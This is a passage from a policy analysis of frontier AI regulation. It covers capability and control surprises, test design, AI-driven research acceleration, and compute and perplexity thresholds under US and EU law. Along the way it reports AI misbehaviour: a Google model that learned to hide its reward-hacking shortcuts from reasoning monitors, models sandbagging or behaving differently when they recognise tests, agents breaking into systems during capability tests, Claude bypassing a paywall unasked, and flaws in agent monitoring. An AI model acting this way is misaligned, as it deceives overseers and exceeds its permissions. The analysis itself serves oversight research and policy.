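Twenty organisations and five individuals signed a September 16 letter to the Senate's leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They cite the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence that voluntary transparency is not enough. They ask Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set enforceable safety standards, to require independent audits and to let states pass stricter laws. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

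The letter also concludes that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks and plausibly existential ones (risks to humanity's survival). The incidents alone don't establish that. They are a much better argument for requiring companies to report near misses and having outsiders check how companies test and contain their models. Anthropic's reversal between July and September is a good argument for outside checks, since the company's first account of its models was too favourable.

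Requiring more testing could also increase this danger. The break-ins happened in tests that companies ran to measure dangerous abilities, with safeguards deliberately turned off. A law that requires such tests should also set standards for containing them. Those standards need to cover contractors, because one contractor's test environments were involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

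## How capability and control surprises could speed these risks up

Mandatory tests protect people only if they show roughly what a model can do and the safeguards chosen on that basis work. A capability surprise occurs when a model can do more than its makers predicted or measured. A control surprise occurs when a safeguard, or a behaviour that training was supposed to instil, fails unexpectedly. In either case, people are preparing for a weaker or better-behaved model than the one they have.

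In cybersecurity, a capability surprise mainly leaves defenders less time to prepare. Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits came from general training in programming, and defenders had to start repairing software with little warning. In biology, a new model might stop making the mistakes that held novices back in the 2025 laboratory trial, and its developer might not find out for months, because the bench work alone in a trial like that takes eight weeks. For agents, control surprises matter more, because the 2026 break-ins mostly needed skills that the developers already knew their models had.

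The worst case is that both surprises happen together. If, for illustration, a model had a 10% chance each year of having a dangerous ability nobody had measured, and its safeguards had a 10% chance of failing badly, both would happen in 1% of years if the two were unrelated. They are probably related, because a more capable model is better at getting around safeguards, and developers don't build strong safeguards against abilities they haven't noticed. If the unmeasured ability raised the chance of safeguard failure to 40%, the combined chance would be 4%.

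### Why particular skills are hard to predict

During pre-training, developers track a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next fragment of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that loss falls smoothly as training compute increases. Researchers often describe the relationship as

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the error that no amount of training would remove, and a and b are constants estimated from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%.

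This average is a very poor measure of any one skill. If one fragment in a million concerns a particular laboratory technique, a model could halve its error on those fragments without visibly changing its average loss.

Researchers have argued about whether models gain skills suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extending the trend in smaller models' scores. GPT-3's scores on short arithmetic problems, for example, stayed near zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed most of these jumps to the scoring. A model that got four digits of a five-digit answer right scored zero,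 but with partial credit, scores improved smoothly as models got larger.

The reply suggests that capabilities may be easier to forecast, but it is less reassuring about harm, because serious harm often requires a whole chain of steps to succeed. AISI simulates a network attack with 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would complete the attack in 30% of attempts. At 98.4% a step, it would complete 60%. AISI recorded those completion rates, 30% and 60%, for the two versions of Mythos Preview. Real attacks allow retries, so the figures for each step are only illustrative, but they show how a gain of about two percentage points a step could double the number of complete break-ins.

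Forecasting has improved since then, though only for some skills. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described predicting GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. It also gave an example of a task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that scores on some tasks stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring that gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump. Developers now also rely much more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at programming without a matching fall in its loss on ordinary text.

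### Why a test can miss what a model can do

If nobody can predict a skill reliably, the developer has to measure it. The result depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or extra training, to bring out a model's full ability. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers didn't try hard enough. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic (2025) cautioned that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities.

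The number of attempts alone can greatly change the chance that a model succeeds at least once. Suppose a model can exploit a certain program in 2% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who makes 500 is almost certain to. Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, so 500 is a realistic number. Extra attempts help less in biology, where an attacker can't easily check which of 500 answers is right.

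Companies can also afford to run their models for much longer than outsiders can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that they can use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power. That figure is rough, but even if the difference were much smaller, an outside test would be a poor guide to what the same model can do inside the company.

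Developers and users can make a model more capable after it has been tested. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the techniques it surveyed, such as better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates come from older models and depend on the benchmark, and developers now apply many of these techniques before testing. Still, they show why a test result can go out of date even if nobody trains a new model from scratch.

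Sometimes the right test doesn't exist when a model is released. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark came later. The skill matters for safety because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is planning.

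Other tests become too easy. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure. AISI had the same problem with its hacking tasks.

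### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given a random record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

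A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge, but its good behaviour in the test becomes less reassuring. According to PulseAugur's summary, this was among METR's concerns when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognises tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and deliberately underperforms in them.

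Believing it is in a test can make a model behave better or worse. A model trying to look safe would behave better, while the models in the 2026 break-ins behaved worse, partly because they had wrongly concluded that real companies were simulations. Making tests more realistic helps with the first problem but could worsen the second, since training on very realistic simulations gives a model more reason to doubt that a real situation is real.

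### The training accident at Google

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model is about to cheat or break a rule, its reasoning often shows this, and a person or a monitoring program can catch it. Monitoring the reasoning is therefore one of the most useful safeguards for agents, but training can accidentally make it less effective.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the checks but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, even if it still took them.

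According to the passages of Google's report that Cheng quotes, the use of words associated with cheating fell by 61% over the run, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These figures are worse when taken together. If the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A monitoring program that counted suspicious words would still have shown a great improvement over the same period.

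Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty was why it had stopped mentioning them in the first run. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones. Google uses the result to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

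This control surprise came from an ordinary engineering mistake. A company that made the same mistake without noticing could release an agent whose reasoning looked harmless and rely on that reasoning to catch an attempted break-in. It could even relax other safeguards because suspicious words appeared less often.

Cheating during training may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere, as with the model that Anthropic trained on flawed exercises. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved on unrelated ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI followed this up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's production training.

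### AI that speeds up AI research

Both kinds of surprise become harder to manage if models improve faster, and AI now does part of the work of improving them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that automated research and development (R&D) could amplify the other risks it lists, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Faster research would bring dangerous abilities sooner, while software repairs, vaccine production and new laws would still take about as long. Slow institutions make this problem worse, even though they may well set the pace at which society benefits from AI, as Kapoor and colleagues argue.

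The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

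The public part of the calculation uses an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

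METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but much less sure how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI rather than to other changes. It says other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

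### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the most important part of METR's case. According to METR, Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information on "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry and arguably a safety concern too. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny.

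Anthropic's own figures make METR's conclusion more believable. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one indicator in that version. The public statement was defensible, but more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

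The difference matters because companies attach safeguards to thresholds of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed. An estimate ranging from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company is above or below 2, so a developer that waits for proof before acting will usually act too late.

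METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

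Anthropic may not be typical. In its October report, Google says in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and in another that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people stay involved. The two companies may be measuring different things, and neither has published enough for a proper comparison.

### How much of the research AI has to do

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani, METR warns that models' progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up in the same way.

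Much AI research is messy in this sense, because someone has to choose a good question and decide which results matter. But AI can still speed up research a great deal while people make those choices.

If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. A model can therefore be poor at producing finished research and still nearly double the pace by running experiments and writing code. But if humans still do the other half, the speed-up can never exceed 2, however fast the models are. A fivefold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 80% of the work, probably including some of the messier parts.

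METR says AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there, and that METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding progress back.

### Safety margins and the timing of tests

If an ability doubles every three months and a developer tests for it every six months, it can grow fourfold between tests. In general, if d is the doubling time and g is the gap between tests, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(g/d).

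| Doubling time | Growth between monthly tests | Growth over three months | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI's February estimate for hacking tasks) | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 months (the example above) | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |

A developer that tests every six months, and whose models double in capability every three, would need strict safeguards once a model reached a quarter of the dangerous level. If weak elicitation also made the model look half as capable as it was, the developer would need them once it tested at an eighth of that level. If research sped up twofold and halved the doubling time, six-monthly tests would be nearly useless, as the last row shows.

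The danger from a model does not rise in proportion to its capability scores. If a dangerous job takes an expert 40 hours and a model can handle only 10-hour tasks, a fourfold increase in the length of tasks it can complete would be just enough for it to do the job.

An eightfold margin would probably put nearly every frontier model under the strictest safeguards, including many that are harmless. Testing more often would give the same protection with a smaller margin and restrict fewer harmless models, at least where computers can run the tests. Laboratory trials in biology are too slow to repeat that often. A sensible arrangement would use a small margin with frequent automated tests, and keep a larger margin for any danger that only a slow trial can measure.

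A model's abilities improve when its developer trains a new version, connects new tools or finds a better way to use it, so these events should trigger tests as well as the scheduled ones. The tests should also cover safeguards. After Google's accident, for instance, testing only the model's abilities would not have shown that its reasoning had become less informative.

### Why release is too late

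AI companies speed up their research internally, often with models the public has never seen. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A law that applies only at release would not cover the period when a new model is helping to build its successor, and perhaps writing its successor's training exercises. A flaw in the new model's behaviour could then reach its successor before anyone outside the company had tested the new model.

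Internal use can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. During an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia without anyone asking it to, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Anthropic says Claude reached no individual voter records. The harm was trivial, but an agent with access to a company's training code could do much more harm if it bypassed restrictions there without being asked.

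Rules on internal use should therefore start when staff first give a new model real access, and should cover how agents are monitored as well as how their abilities are tested. OpenAI already monitors its internal agents, but researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, found vulnerabilities in that monitoring system during a three-week exercise in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production systems, but METR has not verified this. A regulator could also receive the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's public report, under a duty of confidentiality that would keep it from competitors.

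## Tiers set by training compute

If a rule applies from a model's first internal use, the regulator must identify the model before anyone can test it. Training compute is almost the only useful number available that early. A developer plans a large training run around the chips and time it has, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts.

Lawmakers had other reasons to choose compute. A training run near the American threshold ties up thousands of specialised chips for months, which is hard to do in secret. For many years, the models trained with the most compute were also the most capable, so companies kept buying more. According to Our World in Data, training compute for the notable models in Epoch AI's database has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

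### How to count the operations

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute used in pre-training from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

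A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, the same model would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens.

Another method multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. If a company has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that, it would take about 52 days to train the model above and about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations.

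Developers can still disagree about the total. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those. The rule of thumb also leaves out reinforcement learning, so a developer that does a lot of it has to count those operations separately and add them.

### What each law counts

California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act count in nearly the same way. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification by the developer, so a company can't stay under the line by splitting one model's training into stages. Both texts cover a company from the time it starts such a run. (The bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives prints the threshold as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations. This is presumably a misprint for 10^26.)

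The EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for training. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this broadly and include the compute used to generate artificial training data, which neither American text mentions. Developers may estimate their compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it.

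The rules differ more when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25, bringing the total above 10^26. SB 53 covers a developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself, so neither company seems to be covered. The FRONTIER Act is worded more loosely, so a regulator could argue that the second company has trained a frontier model.

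In Europe, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took and the model is in the systemic-risk tier, the cutoff is a third of the tier's threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24.

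Few modifications come close to these amounts, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than the original training. Europe's one-third rule is sensible for ordinary customers who adapt a model to their business. But it also means that someone who removes an open-weight model's refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning takes on no developer's duties by doing so.

### Ways in and out of the European tier

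A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to belong in Europe's systemic-risk tier. The developer can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's benchmark results, size, autonomy and number of users. The Commission can therefore designate a small, efficient model that the compute threshold misses, but it has to notice the model first, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone that its model might qualify.

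The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, using a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament and the member states can block. It doesn't appear to have done so as of early December 2026, so the threshold is still 10^25.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have neither an exit for harmless models above the line nor an entrance for dangerous ones below it.

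### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends using compute as an initial filter that identifies models deserving closer scrutiny but doesn't decide on its own what safeguards they need. Defenders of compute thresholds don't generally claim that compute measures danger. As with the nuclear hazard categories, the first step can be crude, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to pay for some testing and little else.

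This is a good argument for a low threshold followed by tests. Tests can clear a harmless model that the filter wrongly catches, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested. A first filter should therefore err on the side of catching too many models. The EU's arrangement fits this better than the American texts do, because it has a threshold ten times lower and a way for models to be exempted. The American texts attach duties directly to the threshold of 10^26 operations and add more for companies with high revenue or spending.

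Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss high-risk models.

Distillation is an obvious way for this to happen. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up many of the teacher's skills without repeating its training. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds, even if training the teacher took a hundred times as many. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5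 million. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no such clause.

They also cover only general-purpose models, which excludes biologists' specialised tools, whatever their training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

A count of training operations also does not include how long a model runs when somebody uses it. A model that reasons for an hour can solve problems it would fail if given only a few seconds, even though its training compute is the same.

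### Most Claude models of 2026 were below 10^26

The most damaging evidence against the American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Anthropic, a company it was meant to cover. On December 4, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

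He attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to train a model with the same compute. He says this has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, but compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research because companies need so much of it for experiments. A company can therefore own an enormous number of chips and still keep each training run under the threshold. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever training a model above 10^26, even if it put no limits on its own research.

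*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the count includes post-training, so Anthropic isn't leaving out its reinforcement learning. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough. But the law requires a public report only for each new frontier model, and a very capable Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations isn't one. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, though it could legally stop doing so for those below the threshold. A rival that never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

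The disclosure also weakens the argument that compute is hard to hide. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders can see that a company has many chips, but not how it divides them between training, experiments and serving customers. Our World in Data reports that about half of the models Epoch AI lists as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the top seven models come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic has no model in that group, although it makes some of the most capable models in the world. To know how much compute a model used, a regulator would need the developer's own records and the power to check them.

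### From 10^26 to 10^25 in fifteen months

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which would let a developer reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. To make such an estimate, according to Epoch AI, researchers put many models on a single scale of capability, add data on how much compute each one used, and work out statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software.

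If efficiency rises g-fold a year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. The time needed for a tenfold fall is ln 10 / ln g. With g = 6, that is 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. A capability that needs 10^26 operations now would need only 10^25 by the spring of 2028, and 10^24 by the summer of 2029.

The rate is uncertain, but its exact value has little effect on the conclusion. A tenfold fall would take 25 months at threefold a year and 12 months at tenfold a year, so lawmakers who wanted to keep pace would have to revise the threshold every year or two.

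Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones, which is a reason to be careful with long extrapolations. In an invented example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 4 at 10^25 operations but by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20. Gains measured at the frontier may therefore overstate how quickly a small laboratory could catch up. This matters less for a single step from 10^26 to 10^25, since both are very large runs.

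The fall also makes secret training easier. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. Once 10^25 was enough for the same capability, 1,000 chips could reach it in the same time. BackslashN worries that this could weaken proposed international agreements, which rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters and treating smaller ones as safe. Nesov is less worried, because the more dangerous capabilities may still need at least 10^26 operations even with the latest methods.

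### A threshold that could only rise

The FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of adjusting its thresholds. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold, but the bill grants no matching power to lower it. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the threshold and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall 36-fold in two years, from 10^26 to about 2.8 × 10^24.

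The clause fits badly with the criteria just below it. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But an official who found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help build a biological weapon would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower it. In California, by contrast, the legislature can move the threshold in either direction, and from January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions.

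Raising the threshold can be justified if the aim is to cover only the leading companies, because chips get cheaper and budgets grow, so a fixed threshold gradually covers firms far from the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art in performance. This definition keeps up with progress without being revised, but it would let a model drop out of the top tier after a year or two even if the model could do as much harm as before. The FRONTIER Act's criteria refer to catastrophic risk, and a threshold that can only rise makes little sense for limiting that risk.

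Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to 机器之心. By October, a bill the company had drafted with that threshold was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), predicting that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said on November 30 that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, and that compliance costs would give the largest laboratories an advantage.

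Sacks has a point about cost. On the chips in the earlier example, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, they would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But a test of company size can exempt start-ups without exempting the big laboratories' cheaper models. Four days after Sacks made his comparison with leading models, Kaplan also disclosed that some Claude models at the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, which makes the comparison look much weaker.

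### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

One alternative is to measure how good the training was instead of how much arithmetic it took. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, proposes perplexity as a shared metric for AI developers. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, the prediction error before any reinforcement learning:

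log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI measured this for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%. An unreleased model from November had reached 0.732.

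Loss has a large advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve as well as when companies use more chips, so a developer that reached the same loss with a tenth of the operations would get the same score. It also saturates more slowly than an ordinary benchmark, and it might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Pretraining loss has been informative about the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The measurements may exaggerate the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. It also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects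 the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to pass each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.732 to 0.7 in about two and a half months.

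Companies can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the error per token. If two models each have a total error of 40 on a passage, one that splits it into 50 tokens scores 0.8 and one that splits it into 60 scores 0.67, though they predicted the passage equally well. Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses, which run from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for an unreleased one from November 2026, but these can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. A third party could fix much of the problem by testing every company's models on the same text and dividing the total error by the number of characters.

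Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His first objection is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
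|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz similarly observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from training after pretraining.

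Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse while sacrificing almost nothing. It could change how the training run ends, or train towards a slightly different goal, and recover the lost performance during reinforcement learning. Customers care about a model's capabilities rather than its pretraining loss, so to get a worse capability score a company would have to spoil its product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

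The third objection is about safety. If developers could not improve pre-training, they would probably push reinforcement learning harder, and flaws in the exercises used for it can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, in which the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. Better pre-training also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan concedes this but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

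Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agree with much of the criticism but still favour a loss limit as part of a wider set of controls. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them while a limit was in force, and that capabilities could then jump when somebody lifted the limit, broke it or stole the methods. They also think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers.

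Loss would be hard to use as the only test for a legal tier, because a developer can only forecast it until pre-training is under way. It could be more useful as a check on the compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations matched the loss of models trained with more than 10^26 on a shared test, a regulator would have good reason to examine it more closely.

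## Tiers set by the size of the developer

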